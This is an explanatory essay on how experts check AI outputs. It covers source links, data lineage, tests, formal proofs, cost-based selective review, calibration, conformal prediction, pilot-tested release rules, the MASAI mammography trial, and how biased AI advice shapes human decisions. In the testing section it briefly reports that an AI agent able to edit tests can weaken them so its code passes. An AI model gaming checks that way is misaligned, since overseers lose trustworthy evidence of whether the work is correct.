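Sources help only the people who use them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI answered each question, sometimes with an explanation, three links or both. The researchers did not tell participants that half of the AI's answers were wrong.

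| What people saw | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more often with correct answers and less often with wrong ones. However, people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources and no explanation, and the sources made them more confident in these cases.

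Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and people opened at least one source only about a quarter of the time when they could. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The researchers could not randomize who clicked, so part of this difference may be because more careful readers were more likely to click.

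The sources were also unusually helpful because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a wrong answer often conflicted with its own links. In practice, an AI may repeat an error from a page it found, and then the linked page will contain the same error. The participants also weren't experts. A lawyer knows how to read a case, but she may have 60 citations to check instead of three links.

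Contradictions within an answer gave people another way to catch mistakes. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of the continent's people in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30.3% of the time with these explanations and 16.7% with the consistent ones. The difference may partly reflect differences between the questions, since the researchers had not planned which explanations would contain contradictions.

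### Tracing a claim through the work

A citation links a sentence to a source but doesn't show the steps between them. Data lineage is a record of where data came from and each change that people or software made to it. Suppose an AI reports that a hospital's readmission rate fell from 14% to 11%. With a lineage record, an analyst could trace the 11% back through the calculation and the database query to the patient records. She might find that the second year's query left out patients who had moved to another hospital.

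Such records matter more when several AI agents share a task. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares such work to a game of telephone and traces citation errors in three open research systems to the agents that introduced them. Most agents made many errors, but those that summarized a single document made few. Repairs based on these findings raised citation recall by 5%.

An interface can let the expert inspect and change these steps. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for food scientists. The interface answers questions using FoodAtlas, a database of relationships that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. One entry might record that a food contains a chemical, and another that the chemical is associated with less of a disease.

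The system breaks a question into smaller ones, matches their terms to entries in the database and retrieves the relationships. It shows a summary of this evidence before the answer. The researcher can click a food in the answer to find it on a diagram that connects foods, chemicals and diseases, then open the sentence from the original paper. If the system has matched a term wrongly, she can choose another match and run the question again.

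The design grew out of a trial in which five students used a plain chat window beside tables of evidence. Lee and colleagues deliberately introduced errors during the trial. The students tended to read the answer first and then look for rows that agreed with it. One was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information".

Six food scientists then used VArify for about an hour each. One noticed that a question about heart disease had produced very little evidence and found that the system had matched the term to "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. Correcting the match brought up more relevant results. The same researcher doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound from turmeric, and opened the source. It described an experiment in which scientists had injected curcumin into the blueberries.

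Both discoveries depended on the researcher's knowledge. Someone who knew less about blueberries might have accepted a claim with a citation and a tidy path through the diagram. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that if the retrieved evidence lacks a fact the user doesn't know, nothing on the screen will show that it is missing.

The evaluation shows that experts can use such an interface to find errors, but it had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy or time. One participant found the delayed answer confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the checkbox that revealed it. The summary is also AI-generated, so it may distort the evidence the researcher is supposed to check. A trial with planted errors that compared VArify with an ordinary chat window would show whether the extra inspection is worth the effort.

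### Tests and code that runs

Programmers can check an AI's code by running tests, which give the program an input and compare its output with the expected result. Once someone has decided what that result should be, programmers don't have to judge whether one passage supports another, as they would with a citation.

Suppose a hospital's rule for a drug is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 1,000 mg. An AI writes a program to calculate doses, and a pharmacist tests it with patients of 10 kg and 20 kg. The program correctly returns 150 mg and 300 mg. A program that ignored the maximum would also pass both tests, because the maximum only matters above about 67 kg. A test at 80 kg would expose that error, because the program would return 1,200 mg instead of 1,000 mg.

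Passing tests shows that the program gave the expected results for the inputs tested, under the test conditions. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Testers therefore choose cases near limits and cases that have caused trouble before. They can also check general properties on thousands of random inputs, for example that no dose exceeds 1,000 mg.

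The tests also need to avoid repeating the program's mistakes. If an AI overlooks the maximum dose when it writes the program, it may overlook it again when it writes the tests. An agent that can edit the tests can weaken them so that the program passes. The pharmacist's tests are better evidence if she works out the expected doses from the hospital's protocol and keeps the agent from changing the tests. Other AI systems can review the code, but their reviews also need checking.

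Some faults don't affect the tested output. A program could calculate every dose correctly and still send patients' names to an outside server. An analyst can also rerun an AI's statistical code and get the same average, even though the code silently dropped every patient with a missing blood test. Rerunning the code confirms the arithmetic, but the analyst has to read the code or examine the data to find out which patients were dropped.

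### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input. The definitions, theorem and proof are written in a language precise enough for a computer to check. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a small core program confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. This check works even if an AI found the proof in a way nobody understands. If the checker accepts the proof, the formal theorem follows from its axioms, unless the checker itself is faulty. People can guard against such faults by running a second checker.

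The expert still has to check that the theorem means what she thinks it does. Suppose an AI proves that its sorting program always returns a list in the right order. The same theorem would hold for a program that always returned an empty list. The theorem must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Formal definitions can differ from ordinary usage. Lean's mathematical library, for example, defines any number divided by zero as zero, which is convenient for programmers but can change the meaning of a theorem about ratios. Experts also need to check a theorem's assumptions. If they contradict each other, the theorem can be true only because nothing satisfies them, just as "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because no such number exists. An author can also add an unproved claim as an axiom or leave a marked gap in the proof. Both problems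 are easier to find than a misleading definition, because Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on.

In 2026 the Navier–Stokes equations gave mathematicians a striking example of why the exact statement matters. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and f is any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

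In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a fluid can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* The proof solved the Millennium Prize problem, because a breakdown of this kind counts under the official wording. But it left open whether a fluid could blow up without an outside force.

In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a singularity can form in a fluid with no external force. Terence Tao described the proof that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. The result is stronger than one that allows any smooth force, because zero is itself a smooth force. The proof also has a version that a computer can check.

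A proof checker can confirm both theorems, but a reader could not tell from a label such as "Navier–Stokes blowup, verified" which one it had confirmed. She would have to look for the force f in the formal statement and check what conditions it meets, because infinite speed would be unsurprising if the definitions allowed the force itself to become infinite. She would also need to check how the statement defines a smooth flow and a solution.

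Reading a statement and its definitions can take expertise, but it is usually far less work than following the whole proof. An engineer also has to judge whether the result applies to real water, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous and water consists of molecules. A proof that the equations blow up doesn't show that water in a pipe ever reaches infinite speed.

### Prognosis and judgments of value

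In much expert work, no evidence available at the time of the decision can settle the answer. An AI may estimate that a patient has a 70% chance of surviving for five years. A doctor can check the studies behind the estimate, the patient's measurements and the calculation, but not whether the patient will survive. Even the outcome won't show whether 70% was right, since the patient could have lived or died either way. To test the estimates, researchers would have to compare many of them with what happened to the patients.

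Magesh and colleagues note that if a legal question is new or the law is indeterminate, there may be no set of documents that answers it. A lawyer can then verify every case in an AI's argument and still not know how the court will rule.

Other questions depend on what people value. Suppose an AI recommends chemotherapy that typically adds two months of life and causes severe nausea. An oncologist can verify both effects from the trials, but has to ask the patient whether the extra time is worth the nausea, because neither the trials nor a formal proof can establish that.

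## Which outputs should an expert check?

Suppose a lawyer needs 12 minutes to draft a contract clause and 10 minutes to check one that an AI has drafted. If she checks every clause, the AI saves her two minutes per clause, or less when she finds something to fix. If she checks none, she saves all 12 minutes, but every mistake reaches the client. Most organizations want something in between, so they need a way to choose which outputs to check and evidence that the unchecked ones are good enough.

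### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, q the chance that a check catches and corrects the error, H the harm an uncaught error does, and c the cost of the check. Releasing the output unchecked has an expected loss of pH. Checking it costs c and leaves an expected loss of p(1 − q)H from errors the reviewer misses. Checking is better when c + p(1 − q)H is less than pH, which simplifies to

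p × q × H > c

Suppose checking a clause costs a law firm £10, an uncaught error costs £2,000 and reviewers catch 60% of errors. Checking a clause is worthwhile if its chance of error is above 10 / (0.6 × 2,000), or about 0.8%. If 100 of 1,000 clauses are unusual and have a 5% chance of error, and the other 900 are standard and have a 0.2% chance, only the unusual ones are worth checking.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Expected errors released | Cost of those errors | Total |
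|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | £0 | 6.8 | £13,600 | £13,600 |
| Check everything | £10,000 | 2.7 | £5,440 | £15,440 |
| Check unusual clauses only | £1,000 | 3.8 | £7,600 | £8,600 |

Checking everything is the most expensive policy here, because the firm spends £9,000 on standard clauses to catch about one error.

If the lawyer cannot detect a mistake, q is close to zero and no error rate justifies the check. Better evidence, such as a quotation she can look up, raises q and lowers c. The formula also assumes that she never spoils a correct clause. If she spoiled one in a hundred, at the same cost of £2,000 each, the value of checking an unusual clause would fall from £60 to £41.

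### The reviewer's costs and the employer's

The person who decides whether to check may not bear most of the harm. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. She redoes the task if she finds an error. Her net benefit from checking is

(1 − pₐ) × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ)p_w − C_w] − C_v(s)

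Here pₐ is the chance that the AI is right, and φ(s) is the chance that checking with effort s catches an error. The square bracket is the harm avoided, which is the value of success over failure (b + ℓ) times the chance that the worker gets the task right herself (p_w), minus her cost of redoing it (C_w). C_v(s) is the cost of checking. This is the simple rule, except that corrections take work and can fail, and the worker chooses how carefully to check.

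In their main example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 units more to her employer, which gives her effort only 30% of the weight she does. One such worker spends 2 units of effort doing the task herself, and her most thorough check takes 1 unit and catches 23% of the AI's errors. That check would gain her 0.35 × 0.23 × (14 × 0.75 − 2), or about 0.7 units, which is less than the effort it takes, so she skips it. It would gain her employer about 1.5 units, and the employer would count her effort as only 0.3. Delegating without checking leaves her 0.6 units better off than doing the task herself, but leaves her employer 2 units worse off.

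Nobody in this model is biased or careless. Huang and colleagues also show that a slightly better AI can reduce the quality of work, because it leads people who are poor at checking to delegate. The evidence for the model is thin so far. They fitted it to one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. She matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases when she worked alone and in 15 when she used the AI, while the AI by itself matched them in 14. They estimate that she catches about 9% of the AI's errors, but the estimate depends on the one-case difference between her result with the AI and the AI's own.

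### Calibrated confidence

To use the rule, an organization needs an estimate of p for each output. Many AI systems attach a confidence score to their answers, and developers can calibrate these scores against cases with known answers. Suppose a system gave 200 answers a score of about 90%, and 150 of them were right. The developer would relabel that score as 75%, adjust every other score in the same way, and test the new scores on fresh cases.

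To show a reviewer which outputs to check, confidence scores have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration alone isn't enough. A system that is right on 80% of cases would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer a score of 80%, but a reviewer couldn't use those scores to decide which answers to check first.

Readers of a chatbot's answer usually see no confidence score and have to judge its accuracy from the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared language models' internal confidence with people's estimates of whether the models' answers were right. People who read the usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates were a worse guide to which answers were right than the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers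 were no more accurate.

Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's actual confidence. But rewording can only convey information already in the confidence score, so similar changes helped little with the models that Zhu and colleagues tested.

### Prediction sets and learned deferral

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers, which is larger when the prediction is less certain. Suppose a hospital wants sets that contain the right skin diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

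1. It takes 99 past cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on. For each, it records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis.
2. It sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, which is 0.85 in this example.
3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. If the model gives melanoma 0.55, a harmless mole 0.30 and everything else less than 0.15, the set is melanoma and mole.

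This works because the new patient's number is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 ranks if she comes from the same population as the other 99. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a bad model, but a bad model will produce sets too large to be useful.

Suppose a hospital releases the cases with only one diagnosis in the set and sends the rest to a dermatologist. More than 10% of the released diagnoses could be wrong, because the 90% is an average over all patients. If half the sets contained one diagnosis and 16% of these were wrong, while 4% of the larger sets missed the right answer, the average would still be 90%.

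Experiments on whether conformal prediction sets help people have had mixed results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that, for easy images, the sets had no advantage over showing only the model's top answer. The sets helped somewhat with images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small.

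Learned deferral compares the AI with the expert. Developers collect cases with known answers and record how the AI and the expert each answered them. They then train a model to predict how likely each is to be right on a new case, and send the case to the expert only if her expected advantage is worth her time. If the AI is right on 60% of blurred scans and she is right on 55%, sending them to her wastes her time, however unsure the AI is. But a scan that may show a rare fracture could be worth sending even when the AI is confident, if she is right on 99% of such cases and the AI on 90%. The training data is expensive to collect, and it may not reflect her accuracy if she works differently once her queue contains only hard cases.

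### Combine the judgments or divide the cases?

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants to judge whether statements were true and showed them a calibrated probability from an AI. When the AI gives a 95% probability, anyone who follows it will be right 95% of the time. Participants who saw confident predictions like this were right significantly less often, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also put less effort into these cases.

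The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's probability made no detectable difference. When people had to decide every case, seeing the probability helped, and a three-level signal worked about as well as the exact number.

The experiment used GPT-4o. In an August 2026 update, the researchers estimate that the best policy with GPT-5.6 Sol would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Professionals who know things the AI doesn't should have more to add than laypeople checking facts.

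Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI was not given. Few of the conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers compared the readings with the average judgment of five chest specialists. The AI's readings matched this standard better than those of 78% of the radiologists.

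The clinical history brought the radiologists' readings 4% closer to the standard. The AI's predictions didn't improve the readings on average, although the radiologists did move towards the predictions. With the predictions, the radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when the AI was unsure.

The researchers attribute this to radiologists giving the AI too little weight and also counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray makes pneumonia three times as likely as not. A radiologist sees the shadow, and the AI reports odds of three to one because of the same shadow. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds to nine to one and becomes 90% sure, when the shadow supports only 75%. Double counting seems to be the harmful error in the radiologists' case, because in the researchers' model a person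 who only underweights the AI still benefits from it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory around double counting.

One experimental study of radiologists concludes that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI, so training might change the conclusion. Radiologists who know how cases are assigned could also infer that the AI was unsure about the ones they receive, and might read them differently from the radiologists in the experiment.

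### A release rule tested on pilot cases

Any policy that releases outputs unchecked needs evidence from the organization's own work. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, describe a way to get it. In their system, one model writes an answer, and another scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The first model can then revise the answer and try again. A release rule might be "release the first answer that scores at least 0.95 within three attempts, and otherwise send the task to an expert". Their procedure for gathering the evidence has five steps.

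1. The organization lists candidate rules. It also chooses the error rate it will tolerate, such as 5%, and the risk it will accept of approving a bad rule, such as 10%.
2. For each pilot task, software picks one of the minimum scores at random and runs the AI until an answer reaches it or the attempts run out.
3. An expert judges each answer that reached its minimum score. The pilot stops after a planned number of judgments.
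4. For each rule, software calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true rate were 5%. It approves the rule only if this probability is very small, and the limit is stricter because it tests many rules at once.
5. The organization adopts the approved rule that released the largest share of pilot tasks. If no rule passes, experts keep all the work.

With these settings, there is at least a 90% chance that the adopted rule's true error rate is no more than 5%. The proof assumes that pilot tasks and later tasks are independent draws from the same population, that nobody changes the models or their settings, and that the experts' judgments are the right standard. It holds even if the scores are meaningless.

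Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports, using benchmark answers and a corrected automatic grader in place of experts. Even after ten attempts, about 11% of the AI's answers were wrong, so releasing all of them would have exceeded the 5% limit. With 1,000 judgments, the procedure released an average of 2.5% of new tasks, and with 5,000 it released 24.2%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

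A rule of thumb that used no expert judgments waited for five scores in a row of at least 0.95. It released 76.9% of tasks with an error rate of 5.7%, which slightly exceeded the limit but allowed much more automation. The candidate rules used only three minimum scores (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00), and the procedure almost always selected the strictest. A minimum between 0.95 and 1.00 might have allowed more releases within the limit.

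The guarantee requires expert time. At a release rate of 24.2%, the AI has to handle about 20,700 tasks before the reviews it saves equal the 5,000 judgments. The judgments add much less work if the pilot uses real tasks that experts would have reviewed anyway. On a harder set of questions, the AI was good enough under the strictest rule, with an error rate of only 1.5% in the calibration data, but 800 judgments never gave enough evidence to approve a rule at the 5% limit.

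### How many pilot cases, and for how long?

If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An error-free pilot of 300 cases therefore supports a true error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. The table shows how many cases an organization needs to test a single rule that it chose in advance.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
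|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

These numbers hold only if the experts notice every error in the pilot. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors in 300 cases supports a true error rate below about 1.7%, not 1%. Pilot cases therefore deserve slower and more careful review than everyday ones.

The result may also no longer hold when the cases change. Suppose the AI makes errors in 0.4% of standard leases and 4% of unusual ones, and a firm's pilot contains nine standard leases for every unusual one. The overall error rate is 0.76%. If the firm takes on a new client and half of the firm's leases are then unusual, the rate rises to 2.2%, even though the AI is as accurate as before on each type of lease. A model update from the vendor can also raise the rate overnight. To notice either change, the firm has to keep checking a random sample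 of the outputs it would otherwise release, including ones that the simple rule would leave unchecked.

### The MASAI mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested selective checking on a far larger scale. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram there. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

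*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the AI group's mammograms went to a single reader. That means 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, or 45% fewer. Reading work actually fell by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

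The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the AI workflow narrowly met that standard because the upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), but the trial doesn't rule out a small increase.

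Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the same share of healthy women got a clear result. With AI, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, some of the extra cancers might have been caught in time at the next screening, or might never have caused harm.

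MASAI is better evidence for a hospital than the chest X-ray experiment in one respect, because it compared a whole workflow with normal practice and followed the women for two years. It can't separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. It also provides little evidence about releasing results unchecked, since a radiologist still read every mammogram. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI alone, which found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04).

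### What an average can hide

All these guarantees and most of the trial results are averages over everyone. A conformal set that covers 90% of patients could cover 71% of a group that makes up 5% of patients and 91% of the other 95%. A confidence score can likewise be calibrated overall but too high for one group, so that group's errors would go unchecked more often.

An error-free pilot of 300 cases might include only 15 from the smaller group. Those 15 cases alone support only an error rate below about 18% for that group. To show a rate below 1%, the organization needs 299 error-free cases from that group, which means about 6,000 pilot cases if it samples at random. It can reach that number with a smaller pilot by deliberately including more people from the group, and it can set a separate release rule for them. Both require knowing in advance which groups to look at. The organization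 would have to assess separately whether a gap between groups amounts to social bias.

In MASAI, the improvement in detection was consistent across age and breast density. It held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The whole trial had only 175 interval cancers, so comparisons of missed cancers between small groups would be very uncertain. In November 2026, England launched a screening trial that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A trial of that size could give much firmer answers for smaller groups if it records which women belong to them.

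## What happens to expert judgment when the AI is biased?

A model can do well on average and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. When an expert reviews its recommendations, the harm to that group also depends on which ones she accepts. Employers often count on this review to prevent discrimination. But in several experiments, biased advice led people to make biased decisions, even when they showed no bias without the advice.

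### How bias reaches the final decision

Suppose a city uses an AI to recommend which benefit claims to investigate for fraud, and a caseworker makes the decision. For each group of claimants,

share investigated = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here r is the share of the group's claims that the AI recommends investigating, a is the share of those recommendations that the caseworker accepts, and b is the share of the other claims that she investigates anyway. The AI's bias affects r, while a and b depend on the caseworker.

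In this invented example, fraud is equally common in groups A and B, but the AI recommends investigating 30% of claims from A and 20% from B.

| What the caseworker does | Group A investigated | Group B investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Follows the AI on 80% of claims and decides the rest herself, investigating 25% of them in each group | 29% | 21% | 8 |
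| Rejects the third of group A's flags that rest on a data error, and accepts everything else | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Accepts 90% of flags in group A and 60% in group B, and adds none | 27% | 12% | 15 |

A caseworker who accepts all the AI's recommendations reproduces its bias. She reduces the bias slightly if she makes some even-handed decisions of her own, but to remove it she needs information the AI lacks, such as which records contain the error. If she accepts the AI's flags more readily for group A, she increases the bias. Selective acceptance can produce a gap even when the model is fair. If the AI flagged 25% of both groups and she accepted 90% of the flags for group A but 60% for group B, she would investigate 22.5% of group A and 15% of group B.

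She will rarely be able to tell which of these she is doing. Of every 30 flags in group A, 10 would not exist if the AI treated the group like group B, but nothing marks those 10. Even if she kept a tally, she would need about 290 claims from each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between flag rates of 30% and 20%. At 20 claims a week, half from each group, that would take 29 weeks. Rerunning claims with only the group changed would be much faster, but reviewers seldom have the access to do that.

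### A biased diagnostic model, with and without explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations of a systematically biased model's predictions could help clinicians avoid being misled by it. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including lab results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

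Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations, in points (95% interval) | Change with explanations, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
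| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Yet the explanations should have been unusually revealing, because they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians had to notice that the highlighted area had nothing to do with the lungs and then discount the prediction. Each saw only three biased predictions, mixed with three from a standard model, so they had little chance to learn when to be suspicious.

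The biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. Suppose a single model behaved like the standard model for 90% of a hospital's patients and like the biased one for the other 10%. Without explanations, average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points (0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3), although accuracy for the smaller group would fall by about 11 points. The average would improve unless that group made up about a fifth or more of patients. A hospital that measured only average accuracy could therefore count this model as a success.

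### Telling people what to do, or what the model found

The wording of advice affects how closely people follow it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

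Some participants worked without AI. The others saw advice from a version of the language model GPT-2 that was either even-handed or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. Training the model on 2,000 short example sentences was enough to create this bias. Prescriptive advice recommended an action, such as calling for police help. Descriptive advice only flagged the call for risk of violence. No flag appeared when the model would have recommended medical help.

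The table shows how much race or religion changed the odds that a participant would call the police, with 1 meaning no difference. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called them for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased AI, prescriptive | Biased AI, descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
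| Clinicians: African-American or white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Others: African-American or white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for prescriptive advice differ significantly from 1. Clinical experience did not clearly protect against bias. Participants may have shown no bias without AI partly because the man's race was stated outright, which may put people on their guard in a way that a name or an accent would not.

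A prescriptive recommendation from the biased model multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.82, whereas the model's descriptive flags had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87). Adam and colleagues conclude that the flags left people enough leeway to use their own unbiased judgment. The flags did leave that leeway, but largely because people ignored them. Among participants who weren't clinicians, even the unbiased model's flags had no clear effect. Ignoring flags keeps a model's bias from spreading, but it also means missing warnings about violent patients.

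More encouragingly, clinicians ignored flags from the biased model but gave some weight to flags from the unbiased one, which multiplied their odds of calling the police by 1.57. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it recommended calling the police so often. If that is right, descriptive wording may offer less protection against a model that flags one group more and another less without raising the total number of flags.

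### Choosing between equally good candidates

Biased advice is especially hard to resist in hiring, because several applicants may be equally suitable. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite a survey in *No Thoughts Just AI* in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. To find out what that review achieves, they asked 528 US adults to choose three of five applicants to interview for each job, with four minutes to read the resumes.

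Two of the qualified applicants were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified. Names and club memberships indicated race, and earlier raters had judged the qualified applicants' work histories about equally good. Each participant had to choose three people from these two equal pairs, and so had to favor one group.

Participants made their first choice without AI and then saw recommendations from three simulated AIs in random order. One treated both groups equally. Another was moderately biased, at a level based on how three real language models ranked similar resumes. The third recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. Some participants saw bias that matched common American stereotypes, and others saw the reverse.

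| AI's recommendations for high-paid jobs | How often the AI favored white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Equal | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| White applicants only | 100% | 90% |
| No white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly, whether the AI favored white or non-white applicants. The AI also influenced participants who called its recommendations poor. They were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favor white applicants for high-paid jobs when it recommended only non-white applicants than when they saw no advice.

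The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants followed severe bias about 90% of the time, and suggests that because they didn't always follow it, some may have recognized the bias without being able to overcome it. They may also have had little reason to resist, since the applicants were equally good and some had to be turned down, which made the AI's choice as defensible as any other. But breaking ties this way across a hundred vacancies adds up to discrimination.

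Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, written by members of the research team, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't deal with this problem. The team's experiment supports that argument for quick screening of similar resumes. It can't show whether an experienced recruiter would object when an AI passed over a clearly stronger applicant, because it included no such applicant.

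To look for a remedy, Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link a racial group with an idea such as high status. Employers often use these tests in bias training. Taking the test was associated with a shift of up to 13 points towards choices that went against stereotypes. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and people's scores did not help predict their choices. This is weak evidence that bias training would help people resist a biased AI.

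### Caseworkers who narrowed a gap

Some professionals do correct a tool's disparities. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines four years of decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to refer for investigation. A tool helps them by using administrative records to estimate the risk that the county will later remove the child from home.

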